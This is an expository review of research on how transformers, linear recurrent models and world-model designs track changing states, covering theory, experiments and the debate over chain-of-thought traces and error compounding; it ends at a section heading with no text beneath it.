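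Merrill and colleagues also compared A5 with two easier tasks that, like A5, have 60 states. One is solvable but still depends on the order of events. Fixed-depth circuits can handle this task at any length, yet the transformers needed more layers as the sequences got longer. Training can therefore make transformers need more layers even when the theory doesn't require them.

Yang and colleagues worked out which finite-state tasks transformers can learn from short sequences and then carry over to longer ones. Earlier work had linked this ability to C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting. Yang's team proved exactly which finite-state tasks C-RASP can express. All of them can be built from one type of component, which checks that brackets match up to some fixed depth of nesting. C-RASP cannot express the overwritable memory cell or counters that wrap around.

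They tested this on 125 tasks. Their models trained on sequences of up to 50 symbols and had to give the correct state after every symbol in sequences of up to 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect far beyond the training length on tasks inside the class, but collapsed soon after length 50 on tasks outside it. These failures are unlikely to be bad luck, because the researchers tried many network sizes and reported the best run for each task. But their models had no information about token positions, which most language models do have, so the set of tasks that language models can handle in practice may be different.

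Transformers' failure at overwriting is surprising, because attention seems well suited to finding the latest line about A. A likely reason is that softmax attention always gives the older lines some weight, and as their number grows, together they can outweigh the latest one. Recurrent models don't have this problem, because a new value replaces the old one in memory. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) proves that state-space models, the family that includes S4 and Mamba, can track values as they are overwritten, and describes this task as a failure case for transformers.

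### Why a swap needs a minus sign

Recurrent models can update a state without moving it up a layer each time, but they have limits too. Most recent designs are linear: each update multiplies the memory by a matrix and adds new information. This lets the model process a text in parallel during training. S4 and Mamba allow only simple matrices, so they can do no better than transformers on the S5 task.

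Gated DeltaNet allows richer ones. Its memory is a matrix $S$, which it updates by

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$$

Here $I$ is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged, $k_t$ is a vector of length 1 that picks out what to edit, $v_t$ is the new content, $\beta_t$ is the strength of the edit, and $\alpha_t$ controls how much the whole memory fades. With $\beta_t = 1$ and no fading, the update overwrites what was stored under $k_t$ with $v_t$.

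For a swap, suppose the memory has one slot for room 1 and one for room 2. The model can choose a $k_t$ that stands for the difference between the slots and write nothing new. The edit then multiplies the memory by one of these matrices, depending on its strength:

$$\beta_t = 1:\ \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \beta_t = 2:\ \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

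The edit leaves the sum of the two slots unchanged and multiplies their difference by $1 - \beta_t$, which is an eigenvalue of the matrix. At strength $\beta_t = 2$, this factor is −1 and the slots swap contents. At strength 1, the factor is 0 and both slots end up with the average, so the memory no longer shows who is where. The restricted version of Gated DeltaNet keeps $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1, so it can shrink the difference but not reverse it. The extended version allows $\beta_t$ up to 2, so it can swap the slots.

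In 2025, Grazzi and colleagues proved that linear recurrent models without negative eigenvalues can't even track a light switch. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* adds a qualification, because their proof assumed exact arithmetic and computers round. Suppose each press multiplies the memory as follows:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.12 \\ 0.15 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1152 \\ 0.1536 \end{pmatrix}$$

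The eigenvalues of this matrix are 0 and 1. In exact arithmetic, the memory is the same after two presses as after one. If the computer instead rounds every product to two decimals before adding, the first press gives (0.11, 0.16) and the second returns the memory to (0.12, 0.15). The memory then alternates between these two states forever, which is the correct behavior for a light switch.

Using such examples, the paper proves that the restricted version can express every overwriting task and some tasks from the third row of the table. Training might never produce such a delicate solution, but the restricted version did unexpectedly well on third-row tasks in the paper's experiments.

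Negative eigenvalues aren't sufficient either. *Improved State Mixing in Higher-order and Block Diagonal Linear Recurrent Networks* (Dubinin, Orvieto and Effenberger, 2026) compared two linear designs. The first allowed negative eigenvalues but mixed each number in memory only with its own past values, and it reached only 38 percent accuracy on the S5 task. The second let the numbers within a small block mix freely, and its accuracy rose from 22 percent with blocks of one to 88 percent with blocks of four and 100 percent with blocks of five. Negative eigenvalues let a model reverse a difference, but rearranging items also requires moving content from one slot to another.

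### Tracking variables in code

Most of these experiments give the network the correct state after every event, which ordinary text rarely does. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turns the S5 task into Python sessions. The commands rearrange the values of five variables, and a print statement occasionally reveals some of the values. The model has to track the variables to predict what is printed. The sessions never print all five values at once, because the model could then ignore everything that came before.

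They first fine-tuned a pretrained transformer, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, on sessions of 64 commands. When each command was a single swap, the model's accuracy fell quickly as print statements became rarer. When one command could rearrange all five variables, the model didn't learn the task. This agrees with an earlier result from Liu and colleagues, who hid some of the state labels during training on S5. As the labels became sparser, transformers sometimes failed to find a good solution, while the LSTM kept working.

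Siems and colleagues then trained a transformer and two versions of DeltaNet (Gated DeltaNet without the fading) from scratch, each with 280 million parameters. Only the version with negative eigenvalues reliably learned to track the variables, and it continued to work on sessions longer than those in training. One of its attention-like heads, in layer 12, used the negative eigenvalues that the theory calls for, setting $\beta_t$ close to 2 most of the time. When the researchers restricted that head to non-negative eigenvalues, accuracy dropped sharply. Restricting any other head in the layer made no difference.

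The transformer's failure is harder to interpret because these models trained on 15,000 sessions, while Merrill and Sabharwal's transformers learned a closely related task from 100 million fully labeled sequences. A transformer might also learn from printed values if it saw enough of them. The evidence suggests that transformers need far more explicit information about the state than a suitable recurrent model does.

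Real code can also be harder to track than these sessions because its state may be uncertain. For example, a program may swap two variables only if a random number is below 0.5, so the model needs a belief state instead of a single arrangement. When a print statement rules out one possibility, the remaining probabilities must be divided by their total so that they add up to 1 again, which a linear update can't do. Siems and colleagues show that the numbers in a linear model's memory can therefore shrink exponentially. If every print statement rules out half of the probability, after 100 of them the remaining numbers are about $10^{-30}$ of their original size. A nonlinear recurrent model can rescale its memory at every step, but its training is harder to run in parallel.

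Ordinary training text gives developers little reason to accept that trade-off. Dubinin and colleagues trained language models of about 210 million parameters on web text and measured their perplexity, a measure of prediction error. The LSTM, which had solved the S5 task perfectly, scored 31.6, the worst of all the models. DeltaNet had the best score, 16.6, even though it had failed the S5 task with the same limited training data. The researchers' explanation is that predicting web text mostly rewards retrieving earlier words and associations, and that only a small fraction of tokens depend on a hidden state.

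## The case that written intermediate steps can carry the state

The theorem about fixed depth applies to a model that reads the events and answers at once. A model that writes a reasoning trace before answering runs all its layers again for every token, so it can write down the state after each event and needs to make only one update per run. Defenders of traces conclude that a transformer can track a state until its context is full. They have proofs that suitable weights exist and experiments in which models learn them through training. Their evidence is weaker for sequences longer than those in training.

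### Back to the first layer

When a model writes a result as a token, that token becomes input to the first layer at the next step. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the result to zero. A 48-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore perform up to 48,000 layers of computation in sequence.

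For the five people in five rooms, starting from A1 B2 C3 D4 E5, a trace could look like this:

| Event in the document | Line the model writes |
|---|---|
| A and B swap | A2 B1 C3 D4 E5 |
| B and C swap | A2 B3 C1 D4 E5 |
| A and D swap | A4 B3 C1 D2 E5 |
| C and E swap | A4 B3 C5 D2 E1 |

To write the third line, the model needs only the second line and the third event. It copies the rooms of B, C and E and exchanges those of A and D. The update is just as easy at line 900, but the right event is harder to find. "A and B swap" may occur a hundred times in the document, so the model can't find event 900 by its wording and has to keep count somehow.

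### One written state per event

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can do all this for any system with finitely many states, at any sequence length. They state the result in terms of regular languages, which are sets of sequences that such a system can recognize, for example all lists of swaps that leave A in room 3. For a list of $n$ events, the model writes $n + 1$ tokens, one for the state after each event and one for the verdict on whether the list belongs to the language.

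Merrill and Sabharwal's construction gives every state its own token, so the room example needs 120 of them. At each step, the network spreads its attention evenly over the states written so far, which yields a fraction that encodes how many there are. It uses this count to look up the event with that number. A small network inside the layer then computes the next state from that event and the latest state. Matching the counts is the hard part, because attention produces averages and the same count can appear as different fractions at different positions. The construction solves this by converting each fraction into a vector that depends only on the count.

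This proof does not rely on any unproved conjecture, but the further claim that a transformer could not do the same without a trace assumes that TC0 and NC1 differ, which is still a conjecture.

How much a trace adds depends heavily on its length. A trace that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little because, as Li and colleagues explain, a shallow circuit can check every possible trace in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written. Ten tokens with two possible values each, for example, allow only 1,024 traces. By contrast, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that traces of polynomial length let a transformer solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

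That second result must handle states too large for one token, such as the contents of a computer's memory. In the proof, each token records only what changed at that step. To read a memory cell, the network finds the latest token that recorded a change to it. A trace therefore doesn't have to repeat the whole state after every event, which would be impractical for something like a code repository.

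The proofs idealize the transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal assume simplified attention, log precision and a slightly unusual form of normalization. Real models use fewer bits. Li and colleagues point out that the 16-bit format used by Llama 2 has no number between 256 and 258, so the model can't average evenly over 257 positions. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies a transformer closer to real models and shows that it can still simulate $t$ steps of a general-purpose computer with a number of tokens proportional to $t$. This transformer can't recover its place in memory by averaging over the whole trace, so it writes that place out at regular intervals.

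### Rearrangements with and without a trace

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the S5 task for up to a million steps, with new random sequences at each step. One version learned to write the combined rearrangement after every event before giving its answer, while a second had to answer immediately. The first version also had many more correct intermediate results to learn from. To make the comparison fair, the researchers trained a third version that had to predict the same intermediate results while reading the events, but never received them back as input.

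Even with the extra labels, accuracy without a trace mostly stayed around 20 percent, the same as guessing one of five numbers. With a trace, even networks with few layers learned the task. The scoring favored the versions without a trace, since a trace counted as correct only if every token in it was right.

Some networks that answer immediately can exceed 20 percent, since the best of Liu and colleagues' networks learned the S5 task without a trace. Li and colleagues' experiment shows that a trace makes the task learnable for networks that otherwise fail, and that the benefit comes from feeding the results back in. Lee's earlier test of a large pretrained model showed a similar jump.

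### Inside a model that writes the state

In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to write one token per state on the A5 task and two easier tasks that also have 60 states. These models learned sequences with 100 times as many events as the models had layers. Looped transformers failed on the longer sequences, as did transformers that could produce meaningless pause tokens before answering.

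To check whether the model used its trace, the researchers divided the 60 possible events into groups. Each training sequence contained events from only one group, while the test sequences mixed groups. A shortcut based on patterns in the list of events should fail on the mixed sequences. The model with a trace handled them perfectly, but an LSTM that had learned the original tasks just as well did not.

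The researchers then intervened on the network to find the parts that compute the next state, which were mainly the small networks inside the last few layers. The 60 previous states and 60 events form 3,600 combinations, 60 of which lead to any given new state. Individual neurons tended to respond to the combinations that lead to one particular state, and the researchers could match 90 percent of the neurons in the last layer to a state this way. Two combinations activated almost the same neurons if they led to the same state, and almost entirely different ones if they didn't.

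This is good evidence that the model learned the transition rule, but weaker evidence that it can condense a long history into a state, because the latest written state already summarizes that history. At each step, the network only has to combine that state with one event.

Zhang and colleagues also put wrong states into the trace. An error further back made almost no difference, since the model mainly relies on the latest state. But when the latest state was wrong, the next one was correct only 1.7 percent of the time. A model that faithfully updates the state it has written should get this result, because applying the next rearrangement to a wrong arrangement always gives another wrong arrangement.

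After training on traces with such errors, the model gave the correct next state 89.6 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that it learned to recover the true previous state from its activations at the step before. If so, a model that writes its state as text may also keep a usable copy in its activations.

### Longer sequences than in training

Zhang and colleagues found that a model that can do 20 steps may not be able to do 30, even when each step is the same small job. They trained models on sequences of up to 20 events and measured how often the entire trace was correct.

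| Events | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with trace | 99% | 98.3% | 86.8% | 52.7% | 24% | 8.8% | 0% |
| LSTM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved that ordinary gradient-based training teaches a one-layer transformer to track states by writing out intermediate steps, including in tasks as hard as S5. This goes beyond Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, which shows only that suitable weights exist. How far the skill extends beyond the training length depends on how sharply attention focuses on the right event, which depends on the task.

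If the task is to track the hour hand of a clock, only one rotation takes the hand from 3 to 7, so a model that attends to the wrong event usually gets the wrong result. Training therefore pushes attention firmly onto the right event. If the task is to follow person A while all five people change rooms, 24 of the 120 possible rearrangements take A from room 1 to room 3. Many wrong events give the right result, so attention stays partly spread over them. A longer text has more of these distractors, and the model fails. Huang and colleagues proved that on tasks of this second kind, the model can handle sequences only a constant factor longer than those in training.

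They also proved that a model can get past this limit by training on its own output. It writes traces for sequences of a length it can already handle, trains on them, and can then handle sequences twice as long. In their experiments on S5, the model reached the same level as on the clock-like task after several rounds of this.

Spreading attention may also be a problem for large models. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) gave models puzzles that require finding a series of moves from one arrangement to another. GPT-4o solved 78 percent of puzzles that needed 10 moves and 34 percent of those that needed 30. In failed attempts, the states in the trace drifted from the true ones. Guo, Wu and Yiu suspect that attention to the model's own earlier states weakens as the trace grows, which would make each step more likely to go wrong than the one before. But GPT-4o is an old model,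 and the drop doesn't measure tracking alone, because the puzzles also require the model to search for the right moves.

### How short a trace can be

Writing one state per event takes a lot of computation. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a shorter trace is often not enough in a theoretical model of transformers where each attention head reads only the single best-matching position. For example, if someone may or may not press a light switch at each step, such a transformer needs a trace whose length grows in proportion to the number of steps to tell whether the light is on at the end.

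The proof starts by fixing some of the steps, chosen to draw the attention heads away from the rest. Each vector in the network can then depend on at most a small number of the remaining steps. If the trace is very short compared with the input, fixing a few more steps determines every token in the trace, and also the answer. But most steps are still not fixed, and changing any one of them would change whether the light is on, so a very short trace can't always give the right answer.

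Amiri and colleagues extended this to all finite-state tasks, each of which falls into one of two groups. Some, such as overwriting a value, need no trace. The others, including the room swaps, need a trace that grows in proportion to the number of events.

The trace can contain fewer states than there are steps. The researchers trained ordinary transformers on light-switch sequences of up to 500 steps and left some of the states out of the trace. The models still succeeded when the trace contained about every third state, but not when it was much sparser. Replacing the states with dots helped far less, even when there were many more dots than steps. Dots let a model do more computation in parallel, but they don't carry a result back to the first layer.

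The lower bound may not hold for real transformers, because their attention can average over many positions and could in principle count the presses without any trace. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a real transformer could learn to solve these tasks with a much shorter trace.

### Whether the model uses what it wrote

Writing down the right state helps only if the model then uses it. Mozer and colleagues give an example in which a model chose a secret number in its trace and then answered a guess as if it hadn't chosen one.

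In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, to multiply long numbers step by step and to find the best path through a grid of numbers. They then changed numbers in the middle of the model's written steps to see whether the later steps depended on them. In one calculation of 8493 × 7, they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4, and the model continued from the altered digit and wrote 59471 instead of 59451. In many such tests, the later steps and the final answer changed just as they would in a program whose variable had been altered. Removing all the words from the steps used in training, leaving only numbers and symbols, did not hurt performance, which suggests that the model relies on the stored values.

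Sometimes the model ignored the change, most often because it had a shortcut. When multiplying 7967 by 1000, it copied 7967, so changing a carried digit had no effect on the result of that step. The shortcut gives the right answer, so a correct trace doesn't prove that the model used every line of it.

Zhu and colleagues also found a limit to how much work the model can do between written values. When they merged neighboring values in the grid task, so that each step required up to three of the original operations, accuracy on larger numbers fell to almost zero. A trace can replace a long chain of internal computation only if each step is small enough for the model to complete in a single run.

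### The objection that routine tracking should not need text

Mozer and colleagues accept that a written trace sends information from deep layers back to shallow ones and so carries the state forward, but they call using one a "cop out" for the small inferences that people make without noticing. They say that someone reading a novel doesn't have to keep reminding themselves how two characters are related. In their view, using text for such inferences wastes computation and fills up the context.

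Writing out the intermediate states takes considerable computation. In Li and colleagues' format, each arrangement takes seven tokens, so 1,000 events add about 7,000 tokens of trace. Each new token also attends to all earlier ones, so doubling the number of events roughly quadruples the attention computation. A recurrent model does the same amount of computation for every event. A deeper transformer would be another alternative, since the construction in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* handles 1,000 events with 45 layers and no trace.

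*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) shows that a looped transformer can write down fewer intermediate states and keep the others in its activations. With ten loops, the written trace is a tenth as long. But the amount of sequential computation and the total amount of stored information stay the same, and the paper doesn't show that a model could learn to work this way.

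Written intermediate steps have an advantage over full recurrence in training. A transformer that learns from finished traces can process all positions at once, because the intermediate states are already in the text. When it later writes its own traces, it works step by step, much like a recurrent model. However, someone has to supply traces with correct states, or the model has to produce them itself, as in Huang and colleagues' self-training.

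A trace may also make a model update the state after each event, which it might not otherwise do. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found that pretrained models answering without a trace appear to gather the relevant facts only once they reach the question, rather than updating the state as they read.

Defenders also say that a trace adds nothing from outside, because the same model writes the text and reads it back. The surrounding software only appends each token and runs the network again; it doesn't compute the state. This fairly describes a general-purpose model that writes down where everyone is without being told to. It fits the experiments of Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues less well, because their networks were trained to write traces consisting only of states. A trained output format whose job is to store the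 state counts as an explicit world model under the definition used here. These networks show that a transformer can perform every update itself, but their training helped determine what they wrote down.

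## The case that a separate world model is needed

When a language model writes a trace, one network reads the events, applies the rules and writes down the result. Some researchers would instead have a separate component hold the current state and predict how each action would change it. The best known of them is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years. He left to start a company based on this idea, with a reported $1 billion in seed funding (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026).

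### A component that holds the state

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes a design with six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world from sensor data. A world model fills in facts that the sensors miss, as when a driver hears metal smashing and knows there has been an accident. It also predicts the states that would follow from a series of actions. An actor module proposes the actions, a cost module scores the predicted states, and a short-term memory keeps track of the current and predicted states. The sixth module configures the others for the task.

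In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun said that the state needs to contain only what matters for planning. A self-driving car passing trees on a windy day doesn't need the position of each leaf and couldn't predict it anyway. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is building world models that ignore unpredictable details and predict an abstract representation of what comes next.

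For the five people in five rooms, the memory would hold one arrangement, such as A2 B3 C1 D4 E5. The world model would read the next swap and update the arrangement, and the system could then discard the line it had read.

LeCun has argued that language models can't do this job because text supplies too little training data. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about $10^{15}$ bytes through the eyes, about 50 times as much as the text used to train a large language model. But this argument concerns how a system learns the structure of the physical world. A list of swaps contains everything a reader needs to locate the five people, so a lack of data about the world doesn't explain why a model loses track of them.

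Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, accept that language models represent some states internally, but argue that nothing in next-token training forces a model to update those states consistently. A system with an explicit state can compare its prediction with what it observes next. If its state places B in room 3 and it then observes C there, it can detect the error and correct the state.

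To test this view, they invented a game called FLUX, wrote its rules in ordinary language, and turned them into a simulator. Agents that trained in the simulator with direct access to the game state won about 79 percent of their games, compared with 11 percent for language models that worked from text. The language models made invalid moves and lost track of the state. However, the agents had also practiced the game, so the result doesn't show how much of their advantage came from having the state. Guo and Guo's test with permission logs isolates the effect of having the state more clearly, because the same language model did far better when it read the current state instead of the log.

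### How small errors add up

LeCun's best-known argument against autoregressive models is a short calculation. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

This shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows. LeCun concludes in his slides that autoregressive language models are "doomed" without a major redesign, and PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports the same conclusion from a September 2025 talk.

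Miranda (2026) notes in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is right, but the argument depends on three premises: every step has the same probability of failing, failures are independent, and nothing repairs a failure.

The calculation suits state tracking better than it suits essays. In a discussion of *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a commenter objected that text can depart from what a model saw in training and still be coherent and true. An essay can continue in many acceptable ways, whereas only one arrangement of the five people is correct after each swap. It makes sense, then, to count updates instead of tokens:

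| Accuracy per update | Chance of 1,000 correct updates | Updates until the chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.93% | about 50% | about 990 |
| 99.99% | 90% | about 6,930 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same premises to reach a much more hopeful conclusion. If $p$ is the accuracy per step and $s$ the required chance of success, the longest task a model can do is about

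$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent looks like a tiny gain on a test of single steps, but it makes the achievable task ten times as long. Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, doubt that such gains are affordable. They argue from the scaling laws that govern performance that raising reliability to scientific standards is intractable. Both pairs of claims could be true, since Sinha and colleagues calculate what an extra nine is worth and Coveney and Succi are concerned with what it costs.

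### Some steps are riskier than others

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) rejects the premise that every token is equally risky. It divides an output of $n$ tokens into $k$ key tokens, which depend on distant parts of the text, and the rest, which are easy to predict:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

If 50 of 1,000 tokens are key and have an error rate of 1 percent, and the others have an error rate of 0.001 percent, the whole output is correct about 60 percent of the time. If every token had an error rate of 1 percent, the whole output would almost never be correct.

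State tracking benefits less from this than ordinary prose does. A model can easily copy the punctuation in a trace, but for every swap it must find the right event and apply it to the right arrangement. The number of key tokens therefore grows in proportion to the number of events, and the chance of success still falls exponentially.

The share of documents completed without a mistake also depends on whether mistakes are independent. At 99.9 percent accuracy per update, a model makes one mistake per 1,000 updates on average. If the mistakes are independent, 37 percent of documents with 1,000 swaps have none. If the same number of mistakes is concentrated in a tenth of the documents, with ten in each, 90 percent have none. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) collects evidence that errors fall into a few recurring types. In one set of coding tests, two types covered 86 percent of failures.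 But one of them was the assertion error, which often means only that the program gave a wrong answer, so the figure is weak evidence of a common cause. According to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025), LeCun has also called independence a strong assumption.

### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested how models behave when a simple task gets longer. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. At every turn, they gave the model one or more words and asked it to look up their values, add them to a running total and report the new total. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, the total after those two words is 57. When "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) follow, the total falls to −39.

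The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond the dictionary, because the words specified exactly what to do next. The model also output the total at every turn, so the latest state was always in the text.

With one word per turn and no reasoning before the answer, nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this test, with 32 billion parameters, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, even though the task required no extra knowledge. The models were almost perfect at looking up values or adding two numbers when either was all they had to do. When they received the numbers directly and only had to maintain the total, accuracy still declined slowly. This suggests that much of the difficulty is keeping the state while doing something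 else.

The models also became less accurate from one turn to the next, which contradicts the premise of a constant error rate. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with their own and varied how many were wrong. When the history was fully correct, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did, and making them larger didn't prevent this. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue an error-filled record with more errors.

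So failures aren't independent. This kind of dependence makes it harder to recover after a mistake, but it doesn't change the chance of a flawless run, which depends only on what happens before the first mistake.

Hiding old turns from the model helped considerably. A running total needs no history beyond its latest value, so the model could continue from its last few answers without seeing the earlier errors. This supports LeCun's case for a compact state, although the same language model still did all the updating. Telling models to check their earlier work helped less. The checks used up the context, and reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

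Training models to reason before answering made the largest difference. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones, and their reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Ordinary step-by-step prompting did not have this effect on the Gemma3 models.

The researchers then gave models all the words at once and looked for the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two very large models, couldn't handle more than six words. The table shows results for reasoning models, with the accuracy per step that each result would imply if every step had the same, independent chance of error.

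| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

At its implied rate, GPT-5 would succeed at a 1,000-step task about 90 percent of the time. These models are all from 2025 and newer ones have since replaced them, so the figures show what autoregressive models could already do, not the limit of what they can do.

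Adding numbers is an easy kind of update, because the order doesn't matter and a model can add them in groups. The researchers therefore repeated the test with 2 × 2 matrices, which have to be multiplied in order. No model could reliably multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but the models managed much longer chains when they wrote out their reasoning.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) suggests that such mistakes occur because attention is too imprecise when a text contains many similar tokens. A formula based on this idea matched the error rates of DeepSeek R1 and two Gemini models on several tasks, including some where the prompt supplied the algorithm. If this explanation is right, the models follow the right procedure at each step but sometimes read the wrong item.

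### Whether mistakes are permanent

The assumption that mistakes are never corrected is reasonable for misread swaps, but not for values that later events overwrite. A model may also notice a mistake and go back to correct it.

Miranda proposes a model of errors in which a system can be on track or off track and has some chance of returning at each step. If it goes off track with probability $e$ and returns with probability $r$, the share of time it spends on track approaches

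$$\frac{r}{e+r}$$

With $e$ at 0.1 percent and $r$ at 10 percent, the system is on track 99 percent of the time, no matter how long the task is. Without recovery, it would eventually go off track and stay off track.

Miranda's example of how a model can recover from errors is a strict checker, such as the proof checker Lean, which rejects an invalid step so that the model can try again. This reply partly supports LeCun's point, because the checker is a separate component that contains the rules. A checker also wouldn't help much with the room swaps, because "A2 B3 C1 D4 E5" is a valid arrangement even when it is the wrong one, and the checker could detect the error only by tracking the swaps itself.

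World models also accumulate errors when they predict many steps ahead. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) describes this problem in a model of the type LeCun recommends, which predicts abstract representations. To evaluate a plan, the model predicts the state after one action and uses that prediction as the input for the next, so early errors can build up. *World Models* (2026), a survey, reports a similar decline in accuracy when language models predict future states as text. Errors can accumulate in any system that uses its own approximate predictions as input, whether or not it writes text. An exact program, such as Lee's table of arrangements, avoids this at the update step.

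Advocates of world models can reply that their systems don't have to predict many steps ahead without new observations, because sensor data can correct the state after each real action. This is an advantage when the state can be observed repeatedly, but a language model can also use new information if someone puts it in the context. Observation helps neither kind of system when a document lists 1,000 swaps without stating where anyone ended up.

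### A language model trained to write program state

Code world models make it harder to say what counts as a separate world model, because they are themselves autoregressive language models, trained on records of running Python programs. Each record alternates between a line of code and the values of the variables after that line runs. For example, if `x` is 3 and the next line is `y = x + 1`, the model would write that line, then write that `x` is unchanged and `y` is 4. To predict what a program will do, the model writes such a record one line and one state at a time.

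Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, tested CWM, a transformer of this kind. On two standard sets of short programs, CWM predicted the output correctly 85.0 and 91.4 percent of the time. Some of its failures occurred because it writes out the state at every step, so its output for long-running programs exceeds the length limit.

Many other failures involved text strings. Rahmani nested simple functions five deep and found that CWM was always right for numbers, lists and other non-string values, though with only ten examples of each type. For strings, its accuracy fell from 75 percent at two levels to 25 percent at five. Rahmani blames the way the system splits text into tokens. The characters "-." form one token by themselves but are grouped differently inside "a-.-.b", so the model may fail to find them there. Writing the state down doesn't help much if the model has trouble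 reading the written form.

Rahmani tested long sequences with the S5 task, written as Python commands that rearrange five variables. CWM wrote out the full state after every command, yet its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 commands. GPT-5 also got worse as the sequences grew.

CWM usually went wrong by writing a command that wasn't the next one in the program. It then applied that command, and every later state was wrong. When Rahmani inserted the correct command at each step and had CWM generate only the new state, accuracy at 128 commands was 90 percent, or about 99.92 percent per update. If that rate stayed constant, CWM would complete 1,000 updates without an error about 44 percent of the time.

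Rahmani concludes that CWM can carry the state forward and that its failures come mainly from generating the wrong actions. That is true of the five variables, but running a program also requires tracking which line comes next, and CWM lost track of that. If the state includes the model's place in the program, CWM failed at state tracking. Transformers that write traces for the room swaps also have to find the next event.

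The difference matters in practice because events often arrive one at a time. In a game, the opponent announces each move, so the player doesn't have to look for it in a long list. Rahmani's test with correct commands resembles this situation, and in that test a transformer that writes its state did well for at least 128 steps.

### What counts as explicit

Under the definition used here, CWM has an explicit world model, because its developers trained it to write out the state. It therefore supports the claim that making a model write out the full state is useful. Rahmani also rewrote the programs that CWM had got wrong so that they showed intermediate values. This raised accuracy on the first set from 85.0 to 90.4 percent, which further supports the claim.

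But CWM is also evidence against the need for a separate component. A single transformer reads the program, computes each new state and writes it down one token at a time, a procedure that should fail according to LeCun's calculation. The comparison with GPT-5 can't show how much the special training contributed, because the two models differ in many other ways.

LeCun would probably not accept CWM as an example of the design he proposed, because it has no separate modules, learned from text, and predicts every variable instead of an abstract summary. CWM comes closer to what Alaswad and colleagues ask for, which is an explicit state and a rule for updating it. But they also want the state to have a fixed size and to replace the history, while CWM's record grows with every line.

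Other definitions are much looser. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses the term "language world model" for any text generator that predicts what an environment will show next, given the interaction so far. Zhu argues that a separate world model isn't required, because one predictive model can learn both how to act and what actions lead to. Ordinary text describes many actions and their consequences, and a model trained to predict it may learn those consequences too.

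*From Tokens to States* (2026) goes furthest and treats every autoregressive language model as a world model. The state is the text so far, the action is the choice of the next token, and the transition adds that token to the end. This is formally correct, but software performs that transition without error. After "A and B swap", the new state is the same document with one more line. It doesn't record who is now in which room, so the model still has to work that out.

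## Whether models update a state at each step or reconstruct it when asked

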